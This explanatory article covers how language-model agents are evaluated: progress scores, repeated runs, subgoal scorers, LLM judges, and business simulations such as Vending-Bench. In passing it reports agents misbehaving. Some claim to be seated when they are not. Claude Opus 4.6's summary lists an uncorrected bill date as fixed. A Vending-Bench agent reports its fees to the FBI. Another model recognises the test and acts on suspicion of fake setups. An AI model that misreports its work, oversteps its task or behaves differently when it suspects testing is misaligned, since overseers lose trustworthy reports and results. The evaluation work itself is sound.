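# Progress scores and repeated runs in the evaluation of language-model agents

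## What a run in a simulated environment produces

A language-model agent is a large language model together with a program that feeds it observations and carries out the actions it writes. Developers and researchers test these agents in simulated environments, such as text games, mock offices, simulated businesses and practice computer networks. A simulated environment is a software world whose state changes with the agent's actions and which an evaluator can repeatedly reset to the same starting point. Evaluators summarize most published tests as a success rate, the share of attempts that met the full goal. They can learn more from the same tests by using a progress score, which grades how far an attempt got or how much it achieved, and by repeating a task to see how much the result varies when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

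### From reset to final check

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of text-only household games that researchers still use to test agents. One sample game is set in a bathroom. Resetting it puts every object in its starting place and returns a short text that lists the furniture (six drawers, a countertop, two sink basins and so on) and gives the goal of putting a clean cloth in the bathtub basin. The text leaves out where the cloths are.

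So the agent has to search. It goes to a drawer, opens it, finds a candle and closes it again. It then goes to the countertop, finds two cloths and takes one. It walks to a sink basin, cleans the cloth, walks to the bathtub basin and puts the cloth in. After this ninth command, the game returns "You won!"

The game stores its state as a list of facts, called predicates. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, a player stands at a closed microwave with a mug inside. The command to open the microwave replaces the fact "closed" with "open" and leaves the mug where it was. A text generator then turns the relevant facts into the next observation. If a command is impossible or changes nothing, the agent reads only "Nothing happens."

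The ALFWorld code does all of this in one loop. At each step, the language model writes a command, and the code returns the new observation, a score, a flag that marks the end of the game, and extra information, which can include a list of the commands the game would currently accept. The prompts in *ReAct* (2022), an early method for building such agents, included sample games in which a written thought about what to do next comes before the command.

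The end of a run and the success of a run are separate facts. A run may end because the agent stops, because the environment reaches a final state, because of an error, or because the budget (the limit on tokens, steps, time or money) runs out. *Beyond Timestamps* (2026), which trains agents on ALFWorld, counts a success only when the environment verifies the complete goal, so a run that exhausts its budget is a failure. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, write the rule as a formula. If the goal has K conditions, and g₁ to g_K each equal 1 when their condition holds in the final state and 0 when it does not, then

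success = g₁ × g₂ × … × g_K

and a single unmet condition makes the whole product zero.

The check has to be based on the environment's state because the agent's own account is unreliable. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model must steer a simulated body to a couch and sit down. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model both issued the sit command, stopped, and reported that they were seated, but the check found that neither was. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction. When a flight-booking agent writes "Your flight has been booked," the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

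### What an evaluator can record

Success is one bit per run. Most environments can supply a good deal more, starting with the separate conditions inside the product. For the task "put a hot potato on the countertop", Shridhar and colleagues count three: something has become hot, a potato is on the countertop, and the potato on the countertop is a hot one. An agent that delivers a cold potato has met one condition of three. (*AgentBoard* (2024) made partial credit of this general kind, under the name progress rate, one of its main measures.)

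An evaluator who logs such scores at every step can see how a run developed as well as how it ended. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon failed an ALFWorld task with a spoon and a science-game task about electrical conductivity. In the spoon task, it had reached one third of the goal by step 16 and was still there at the 120-step limit. In the conductivity task, its score climbed to 83 but ended at −100. A developer trying to fix the agent would treat a long stall very differently from a late collapse, but the success rate does not distinguish between them.

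Some environments also produce a final quantity, such as the money in a simulated firm's account or the distance between an object and its target. To plug in a charger, a simulated robot had to bring the plug within 0.5 cm and about 11 degrees of the right position. Gemini 4 Argon met the angle requirement, finishing 4 degrees off, but left the plug 15.9 cm away.

A run also shows how much time an agent takes and how many tokens it uses (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for). On an ALFWorld task with a bar of soap, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol succeeded in six rounds of model output and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in seven, yet Sol took 434 seconds and Fable 198. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra failed only 31 of 157 planning tasks, but those 31 runs used 55.5% of its tokens. That share is partly a result of the test's design, since the tasks that accounted for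 most of the tokens used in failed runs also had far larger budgets than the others.

Even a verified success shows only that the environment reached the required final state. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script that uses no language model. It visits the furniture in a fixed order, based on where objects of the required kind usually lay in the training games, and at each stop checks only whether the object is there. The script solved all 134 games of ALFWorld's "unseen" test set, which takes place in rooms that the training games do not include. Trained agents complete about 90% of ALFWorld's tasks. When Chen and Chen blanked out every observation, the strongest of the six models they tested still solved 74.6% of the games, down from 91.8%. It could do so because it still received the list of acceptable commands, which includes "take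 bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is in view.

### Agent, model, task, run and seed

Whether the model gets that list depends on the scaffold (often called a "harness"), the program around the model that sets its prompt, tools, memory and limits. As Anthropic points out, a test score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing the model alone to testing an engine, and testing the agent to testing the whole car. The scaffold can also greatly affect the cost of a run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran the same job on the same hosted model through two coding scaffolds. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 through one and $1.86 through the other.

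A task is one starting state and goal. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh reset; other authors call it a trial, episode or rollout. An evaluator can get 134 runs by playing 134 games once each or one game 134 times, but learns quite different things from each. Playing each task once is still common, as Chen and Chen did with their models and Huang and colleagues did with their planning tasks.

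A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. In TextWorld, the engine under ALFWorld, the environment's seed fixes the shuffled order in which the games come up. It does not control the language model's output, which is also random because a sampler draws each token from the probabilities the model assigns. Two runs with the same seed, starting room and goal can therefore differ from the first command. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiments, the seed number was only a label that no part of the code read.

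### Five runs instead of one

Suppose three agents each attempt a task five times. The task has ten subgoals, which are intermediate states that a scorer can detect and credit, and full success requires reaching all ten. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Subgoals reached in runs 1 to 5 | Full successes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 2, 1, 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 |
| B | 5, 8, 7, 6, 9 | 0 of 5 | 7 |
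| C | 10, 4, 8, 10, 3 | 2 of 5 | 7 |

Agents A and B are equal on success but have very different progress scores. A short calculation shows how far to trust the difference.

B's *mean* is the sum of its scores divided by the number of runs, 35 / 5 = 7. The *standard deviation* measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. B's runs differ from 7 by −2, 1, 0, −1 and 2, and the squares of these differences add up to 10. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs, because the mean came from the same five scores) gives 2.5, and the square root of that is 1.58. The *standard error* measures how far an estimated mean typically lies from the true mean, which is the mean that infinitely many runs would give. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 1.58 / √5 = 0.71.

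A *confidence interval* is a range around the mean, calculated from the standard error. With five runs, the usual 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side of the mean, so B's goes from 5.0 to 9.0 and A's from 0.8 to 3.2. The multiplier falls towards 1.96 as the number of runs increases. The 95% means that if many evaluators repeated the whole five-run study and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean.

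More runs reduce the standard error, but halving it takes four times as many. They do not reduce the standard deviation, because that is a property of the agent on that task. Papers report either one after a ± sign. Huang and colleagues report standard deviations, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports standard errors. With five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so readers need to check the caption to see which is reported.

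A single pass or fail is most misleading for agent C. If its true chance of success is 40%, two evaluators who each run it once will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Of evaluators who run it five times, about 8% will see no success (0.6⁵) and may conclude that it can't do the task. The mean also doesn't show how B and C differ. Both average 7, but B reliably gets most of the way and never finishes, while C either finishes or ends anywhere from 3 to 8. C's standard deviation is 3.3, twice B's. Its 95% interval by the recipe above would run from 2.9 to 11.1 on a scale that stops at 10, which shows how rough the recipe is for five scores with a ceiling.

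### The precedent in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers, who train programs by trial and error with a numerical reward, met this problem years before language-model agents existed. Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). If the groups had been labelled as two different algorithms, readers would have concluded that one was better. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

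In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how much scores based on few runs vary on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, for which most earlier papers had reported three or five runs. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small sets of each algorithm's runs and compared the resulting headline scores. The scores varied enough to put published rankings in doubt. For example, the algorithm DER may be better than a rival with a higher reported score. The team estimated that resolving the uncertainty in the median score, which papers on this benchmark usually quoted, would take 50 to 100 runs, too many for most research budgets.

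The parallel with language-model agents is imperfect. Each of those runs trained a new agent from scratch, so the spread includes luck in training, whereas an evaluator who reruns a language-model agent normally uses a model that has finished training. *Let's Play Again* (2019) is a closer parallel because it examined how much the results of a single trained Atari agent vary. Language-model agents' results also vary between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of scaffold and model 52 times each on one programming task, and identical runs of a single pairing typically varied more than the six pairings' averages did.

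### These tasks, or tasks like these

The intervals for A and B concern one task. Running it a thousand times would give a precise estimate of how the agents do on that task, but no information about the next one. Similarly, an evaluation with many tasks can be used to estimate how an agent does on exactly those tasks, or how it would do on others of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, works out the statistics for both, under the names benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

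The estimate may be the same number for exactly these tasks and for other tasks of the kind, but it is more uncertain for the other tasks. Chance variation between runs is the only source of uncertainty about these tasks. Generalizing to others adds uncertainty from which tasks ended up in the test, so the interval has to be wider. Extra runs of the same tasks cannot remove this added uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions.

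"The same kind" also needs a definition. Chen and Chen's script does well on new ALFWorld rooms because objects lie in similar places from room to room, and they expect such a script to do worse where layouts are less regular. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra completed 80% of the 157 planning tasks, which came from six sources, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 64%. Without the 94 tasks from two of those sources, Astra's rate falls to 67% and Fable's to 33%.

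## Scoring progress by subgoals and by distance from the goal

In 2024, success rates barely distinguished weaker agents, because most of them failed nearly every task. In response, *AgentBoard* assembled just over 1,000 tasks from nine environments, including ALFWorld, a simulated web shop, a set of text adventures and a spreadsheet. It gave each environment a scorer that tracks how close a run has come to its goal. Later benchmarks have changed almost every part of this design, but the original still shows how such a score works and where it can mislead.

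### Matching states and counting subgoals

A scorer has to compare the environment's current state with the goal. Write sᵢ for the state after step i, g for the goal, and f(sᵢ, g) for a matching score that runs from 0 (nothing matches) to 1 (everything does). Where the team could compare states directly, progress after step t is the best match so far:

progress(t) = the largest f(sᵢ, g) for i = 0, 1, …, t

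In the simplest case, a set of planning puzzles, f is the share of the goal's facts that currently hold. If the goal is "block a is on block b, and block b is on the table" and both blocks are on the table, one of the two facts holds and f is 0.5.

In other environments, the states along the way don't resemble the goal in any useful sense. An egg in the agent's hand is no more "in the microwave" than an egg in the fridge. For these, the team split the goal into K subgoals, g₁ to g_K, and set f(sᵢ, gₖ) to 1 if the state meets subgoal k and to 0 if it does not. Progress is then the highest share of subgoals met:

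progress(t) = the largest [f(sᵢ, g₁) + … + f(sᵢ, g_K)] / K for i = 0, 1, …, t

The paper's example task, "clean an egg and put it in microwave", has four subgoals (open the fridge, take the egg, clean it at the sink, put it in the microwave), so each is worth 0.25.

| Command | Subgoal met | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| go to fridge | none | 0 |
| open fridge | fridge open | 0.25 |
| take egg from fridge | egg taken | 0.50 |
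| go to sink | none | 0.50 |
| clean egg at sink | egg clean | 0.75 |
| go to microwave | none | 0.75 |
| open microwave | none | 0.75 |
| put egg in microwave | egg in microwave | 1.00 |

The jump from 0 to 0.25 comes from a GPT-4 run printed in the paper, and the other rows complete the example with a direct route. An agent that searched six cupboards on its way to the sink would get the same scores, but later.

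The second formula, read literally, would not give the last row. In the final state the fridge is open, the egg is clean and the egg is in the microwave, but the agent is no longer holding the egg, so only three of the four subgoals are met. The team's slides for *AgentBoard* show that, in practice, the scorer continues to count a subgoal once it has been met. On a similar task with a bowl, progress goes 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1, so the bowl still counts as picked up after the agent has put it down.

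The distinction matters when subgoals can conflict. Suppose the goal is to have a lamp on and a door closed, and an agent switches the lamp on, switches it off again and then closes the door. Its best single state scores 0.5, but a tally of the subgoals it met along the way reaches 1, although the two conditions never held together. For ALFWorld, the team avoided this by making the game's success signal the last subgoal, so no run can score 1 without succeeding.

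### Where the subgoals came from

For each environment, one member of the team wrote the subgoals and at least two others checked the work. In ALFWorld, that person wrote text patterns such as "You pick up the pencil", and the scorer looks for them in the game's replies. The checkers played the tasks through an interface that showed the score after each command, and they flagged any score that seemed unreasonable.

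In the second of three rounds, two checkers sampled five to ten tasks per environment. They found annotation errors in 25% of the sampled text adventures and 10% of the sampled ALFWorld tasks, but found none in five of the nine environments. The team then corrected the errors and looked for others like them. Samples this small can miss errors. If one task in ten had an error, a sample of ten would contain none about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

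A fixed list of subgoals also assumes that there is one way to do a task, at least in outline. An agent can vaporize a liquid on a stove or in a blast furnace, but if the subgoal specifies the stove, an agent that uses the furnace gets no credit. The team edited such tasks until each had a single sequence of subgoals. The paper reports that under 5% of tasks were edited, but 36 of the 40 edited tasks were among the 90 in ScienceWorld, a text game about laboratory work.

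One original ScienceWorld task is to freeze orange juice. The edited version specifies the kitchen and lists the equipment: a metal pot, a freezer, a thermometer and a fridge. According to the paper, the edits don't change the difficulty. That seems doubtful for this task, since an agent that knows the room and the tools has less to find out.

To test the finished score, the team collected 60 runs from three models in each of eight environments. Four people rated every run at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between their average rating and the automatic score was above 0.95 in every environment.

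The correlation is reassuring, with two reservations. The four raters were authors of the paper, so they knew how the team had divided up the tasks, and an outsider might have valued the steps differently. Also, a correlation shows only that two sets of scores rise and fall together. A scorer that started every run at 40% and scaled real progress to fit the remaining 60% would still correlate perfectly with the raters.

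### What the score separated

The paper's main example of the score's value compares two small open models. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had similar success rates, 2.1% and 3.9%, but their progress rates were further apart, at 18.9% and 24.6%.

The paper's repeat measurements make the example less convincing. Average success was 0.6 ± 0.2% for the Llama model and 3.6 ± 0.1% for Mistral, while average progress was 19.1 ± 1.9% for Llama and 22.6 ± 0.2% for Mistral. The gap in progress is slightly larger but also more uncertain, and the success rates alone would have distinguished the two models.

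The text adventures better illustrate the value of a progress rate. Of the 19 models tested, 13 finished none of the 20 games, so a success rate cannot rank them. Their progress rates ranged from 0% for CodeLlama-13b to 20.4% for Claude 2.

Progress scores and success rates sometimes rank agents in opposite orders. CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress score than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). The team traced this to tool-using tasks in which the larger model often failed to issue the final "finish" command. Whether that omission is a trivial slip or a real failure depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

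### Four ways the score can mislead

Because the score is a running maximum, it never falls, even when the agent undoes its progress. This is sometimes right. Suppose the goal is a tower with block a on b and b on c, and a is already on b. The agent has to take a off before it can move b, and without the maximum this necessary move would lower the score from 0.5 to 0. But the score also doesn't fall when the agent does damage. Gemini 4 Argon's run on the conductivity task ended at −100, and a running maximum would have given it 83.

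A matching score measures how closely the current state resembles the goal, so two states of the tower can have the same score but need different numbers of moves to finish. With a on b and c standing apart, the agent scores 0.5 and is three moves from the goal. With b on c and a on the table, it also scores 0.5 but is one move away.

AgentBoard gives each subgoal equal weight. In the orange-juice task, the five subgoals are entering the kitchen, opening the freezer, opening the fridge, taking a temperature reading and having solid juice. An agent that enters the kitchen and opens the freezer and fridge therefore gets 60%, even though the juice is still liquid. The AgentBoard team saw the opposite problem in ScienceWorld's original scoring, which gave nearly all the points for a few widely spaced milestones and about one point for each useful preparatory step. An agent could therefore do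 a lot and score almost nothing.

Even the edited tasks can penalize a sensible shortcut. An agent that froze the juice in the freezer and never opened the fridge would lose a fifth of its score under the formula.

The clearest example of free credit is in WebShop, where an agent has to buy a product that fits a written request. A product's score is the share of the requested attributes, options and price limit that it satisfies, reduced if the product is of the wrong type. The scorer then averages the scores of the best product among the search results, the best available version of the product the agent opened, and the version it ordered.

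In an invented example, a customer requests a jacket with two attributes, two options (colour and size) and a price limit, which makes five conditions. The agent finds a jacket that can meet all five (scoring 1), opens its page (1), and orders it without choosing a colour or size (3/5). Its progress is the mean of these scores, 0.87, even though the customer gets the wrong jacket.

Sixteen of the 19 models had progress scores between 68% and 77% on WebShop, while their success rates ranged from 11.6% to 39.0%. Lemur-70b, with the lowest success rate of the sixteen, scored 71.8% for progress, and GPT-4, with the highest, scored 76.5%. Agents seem to get much of the progress score with little skill, probably because the shop's search engine finds products that already meet much of the request. An evaluator could measure how much by scoring a script that pastes the request into the search box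 and buys the first result, much as Chen and Chen did with their script for ALFWorld.

This also affects the overall progress rate, because it is an unweighted average of the nine environments' rates. WebShop alone accounts for 7.1 of Llama2-13b's 18.9 points.

### Weighted checkpoints in office tasks

Task writers can give more points to more important subgoals. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with 175 tasks, in which agents browse internal websites, write code and message simulated colleagues. Each task has checkpoints worth different numbers of points, and someone who had not written the tasks reviewed the points for consistency. Most of the checkpoint graders are short programs that inspect files, websites or the record of the agent's actions.

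Xu and colleagues also wanted finishing to count for more than nearly finishing, so they reserved half the score for it:

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

A run with three quarters of the points gets 0.375, and the last checkpoint lifts a run from somewhere below 0.5 straight to 1.

The partial score understates the share of available points that an agent earned, because the formula halves the credit for tasks the agent failed. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. The 9-point difference comes from the 69.7% of tasks that it failed, on which its partial score averaged about 13%. Without the halving, it earned about 26% of the available points on those tasks and about 48% over all tasks.

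Weights also interact with the order of the work. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in 23 real office applications, with weighted checks on the final state. In one task, the agent had to add a company, Arcturus Digital, as a customer in an accounting program and then record invoices and a payment for it. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in the contact person's name as well as the company's, so the program registered the customer as a person, and everything that followed was recorded under that customer.

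The check for the customer was worth 1 point out of 33. But four later checks, worth 9 points, searched for records under the company's name and found none, so one mistake on a form lowered the score by 10 points. The program's report showed the expected balance of $55,000 next to "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)". The zero is defensible, since a bookkeeper searching for the company would also have found nothing. Still, failing a checkpoint can lower the score by more than its listed weight if other checkpoints depend on it.

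Checking only the final state does solve the problem of undone progress, because work that an agent later destroys earns nothing. It gives up the step-by-step record in exchange. (Shi and colleagues' best model scored 43.9% on checkpoints and completed 3.8% of tasks; how far the first kind of number predicts the second is a separate question, as are the scales that some environments supply themselves, such as money or game points.)

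### Subgoals that a language model judges

Writing a checker for every subgoal is slow. Building TheAgentCompany took about 3,000 hours, and some of its tasks took more than ten hours each. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) replaced the checkers with plain sentences called grading notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi." A language model acting as judge reads the log of the run and assesses whether the agent met each note. It assesses each note several times, and the majority answer is used. The progress score is the share of notes met. The judge is instructed to mark a subgoal incomplete if the log contains no relevant tool call, even if the agent says it completed the subgoal.

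Chong and colleagues ran each task many times and reported the best result, in a measure they call MaxProgressRate@k:

MaxProgressRate@k = the average over tasks of the highest progress among k runs

If three runs of a task score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the task contributes its best score, 0.8, rather than the average, 0.6. The measure is a graded version of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Like pass@k, it never falls as k increases, so two values are comparable only at the same k.

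With enough runs, MaxProgressRate@k stops distinguishing between agents. On a set of easy airline-booking tasks with 20 runs each and a simulated user who gave clear instructions, five of six agents had a MaxProgressRate@20 of 1.00, although their average progress ranged from 0.65 for Mistral Large to 0.95 for GPT-4.1.

Chong and colleagues also measured speed. They used the area under the curve of progress against conversation turns, which rewards early progress, and progress per turn, which is the final progress divided by the number of turns needed to reach it. In one reminder-search task, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 tied on progress per turn at 0.20, but their areas were 0.88 and 0.61 respectively. The Mistral agent called its tools at once, while GPT-5 first asked the user questions, which many users would prefer. In calculating the area, Chong and colleagues also explicitly assume that an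 agent cannot undo a milestone once it is reached, so the area, like the running maximum, does not register progress that the agent later loses.

### How well judges agree with people

The usual measure of agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents on personalized phone tasks, compared its judge with people on 100 runs. The two agreed on 95.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement.

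Chong and colleagues found kappas from 0.60 to 0.94 in eight comparisons, each covering only 27 to 42 subgoals. They counted cases the human rater found ambiguous as agreement, which inflates the kappas. The two lowest values came from the agent that ran on the same model as the judge, GPT-4.1, but the samples are too small to conclude much from this.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a far larger test, with 305 desktop-computer tasks. A language model split the tasks into 2,814 subgoals, and people corrected the list. For each step of the agents' runs, annotators then recorded which subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours.

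The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoal completions, and a second human, working independently, matched them on 95.6%. On a task's overall progress score, the judge was off by 7 percentage points on average and the second human by 4. Judging the whole set cost about $250 with Sol and about $15 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched 91.2% of the labels.

The judge did much worse on the finer questions. Wang and colleagues scored these with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The judge got 74.7 on whether a step had made progress, and the second human got 94.1. On whether a subgoal was feasible (a task may call for a menu option that does not exist), the judge got 61.9 and the second human 91.6. People answered "not feasible" 15.3% of the time and the judge 5.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore used the human labels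 to decide which subgoals to count when ranking agents. An evaluator can reasonably use a model of this kind to identify completed subgoals, but should be wary of its judgments about whether the steps in between made progress.

The ranking is lenient because a subgoal counts as complete if the agent completed it at any step. A run can therefore receive full marks even if the agent later undid part of its work. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first, completing 77.7% of tasks.

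Disagreement between people also limits how closely a judge should be expected to match human labels. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 phone-agent runs as successes or failures, and two students agreed on 88.4% of runs on average. A judge that matched one student on 99% of runs would therefore be reproducing that student's labelling habits.

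When comparing agents, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number. *iOSWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the judge's and people's scores for phone tasks. Of 148 disagreements over single criteria, the judge was too lenient in 79 and too strict in 69. Errors split this evenly largely cancel in an average over many tasks, but they would not cancel if the judge were lenient towards one agent and strict towards another. Wang and colleagues looked for favouritism and were somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol, as judge, ranked four Claude models above itself. This is weak evidence against favouritism, since human graders might have ranked it even lower. A direct test would measure the judge's errors separately for each agent and compare them.

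A judge that reads only the log also cannot tell whether a database really changed, as Chong and colleagues acknowledge. In a second case from Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a bill with the date 19 March, noticed that the task required 20 March, and tried to correct it, but never checked that the correction had worked. Its closing summary listed a bill dated 20 March, while the database still had the 19th. The program that queried the database caught the error. To catch it from the log alone, a judge would have had to notice that the agent never checked the correction.

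## Scores measured in money, game progress or product quality

Subgoal scores depend on someone deciding in advance which steps deserve credit. Some environments don't need a list of subgoals because they already track a quantity that can serve as a score, such as the bank balance of a simulated company, the rating that customers give a shop, or the depth a player has reached in a dungeon. Recording these quantities takes no extra work, but they are harder to interpret than the share of subgoals completed, because an evaluator who learns that an agent made $2,000 still has to find out whether that is a lot.

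### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve product slots, and charges it $2 a day to operate. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices, and instructs a helper program to stock the machine and collect the cash. Each step is easy, and the benchmark tests whether a model can keep doing them for months.

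Everyone the agent deals with is simulated. When the agent writes to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o drafts the reply using facts about the company from a search engine. A program calculates how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a reference price, base sales, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, a price 20% above the reference cuts sales by about 30%. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, adds random noise, and limits sales to the available stock.

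A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the business's final net worth:

net worth = cash in hand + cash still in the machine + unsold goods at their wholesale price

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played once, for five hours, with the same tools. These are six of the ten results:

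| Agent | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

### How the choice of quantity changes the ranking

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average net worth was more than two and a half times the human's, but its runs varied widely. In the shortest run, the agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, failed, announced that the business was closed, and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

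The human's only run scored higher than the model's worst run. Backlund and Petersson point out that this comparison is unfair to the model, because it had five runs in which to do very badly and the human had one. Even if the human and the model were equally good and equally variable, the lowest of the six results would come from the model five times out of six.

Sonnet and o3-mini finished with about the same amount of cash. Only one of their ten runs, by Sonnet, ended with more than the original $500 in cash, and a different run had the highest net worth. In that run, the agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, although it already had stock in storage. The net worth formula counted the growing unsold stock at full wholesale price, whether or not anyone would buy it.

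Net worth also favored agents that did very little. Simulated time advanced only when the agent used a tool, so an agent that never used one would have paid no fees and kept its $500. Four of the nine models averaged less than $500. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked above GPT-4o although it sold less than a tenth as much.

Real businesses can show the same pattern. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test by Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, agents invent and run online businesses. One shop with four sales has lost $177, while another with no sales has lost only $18. Until some of the businesses become profitable, ranking them by profit mostly rewards the agents that spend least.

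### Why the second version counts only the bank balance

The original runs also differed in length. The human's run covered 67 simulated days and was still making sales at the end, while o3-mini reached day 222. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives every agent a full simulated year, unless it goes bankrupt. It scores only the final bank balance so that, according to Andon Labs, agents know exactly what to optimize for. The prompt includes the warning that "unrealized potential profits do not count".

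This removes the credit for hoarded stock, so agents must plan for the closing date by selling their goods and collecting the coins from the machine. The disadvantage is that the score depends heavily on that date. A business with full shelves on the last day scores less than one that has run down its stock, even if a buyer would pay more for the fully stocked one.

The second version is also harder because suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. Scores have still risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra later averaged $15,514.70. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added averages from six runs each: $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

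The leaderboard shows a ± figure next to each average without defining it. The figure is $1,074 for Astra and $2,094 for Claude Opus 5, which averaged $11,181.87. If these are standard deviations over five runs, Astra's $4,333 lead is about four times its standard error. If they are already standard errors, the lead is less than twice its standard error and much less certain.

An evaluator can compare a score in dollars with the cost of running the model. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting the fees from the balances shrinks Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. The balances are in simulated dollars, but an owner choosing between the two models for a real business of this size would make the same calculation.

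The test is now well known, which makes its scores harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. According to a Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognized that it was in a test and recalled from the original paper that every product had an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. That knowledge should help with pricing, but the model also treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a setup, suspected that its trading partners were fake, and placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices. Its score may therefore be a poor measure of how it would run a business it believed was real.

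### A shop with a human reference and a startup without one

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 365 days of an online shop that resells goods from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The simulation uses 98,843 real product records, each with a year of daily demand. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and can act every 12 simulated hours.

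The shop buys from a supplier only after a customer places an order, so it holds no stock and the final score does not have to include a value for unsold goods. The score is the sum of cash, deposit, funds in transit and money owed to the shop. No new orders arrive after the last day, but the simulator runs until open orders are settled, so the agent does not lose the proceeds of a sale made on day 364.

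Shi, Tao and colleagues ran eight models in two scaffolds, three times each. One scaffold is a minimal loop based on ReAct, and the other, Hermes, adds code execution, planning, memory and skill management. The team also tested three people with no e-commerce experience, and a fixed script that replaces inactive products with others from a daily market report.

| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Store rating |
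|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 217.6 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 3.98 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 3.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 4.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 51.3% | 4.04 |
| Script | 24.5 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 3.76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 925 | 44.5% | 3.90 |

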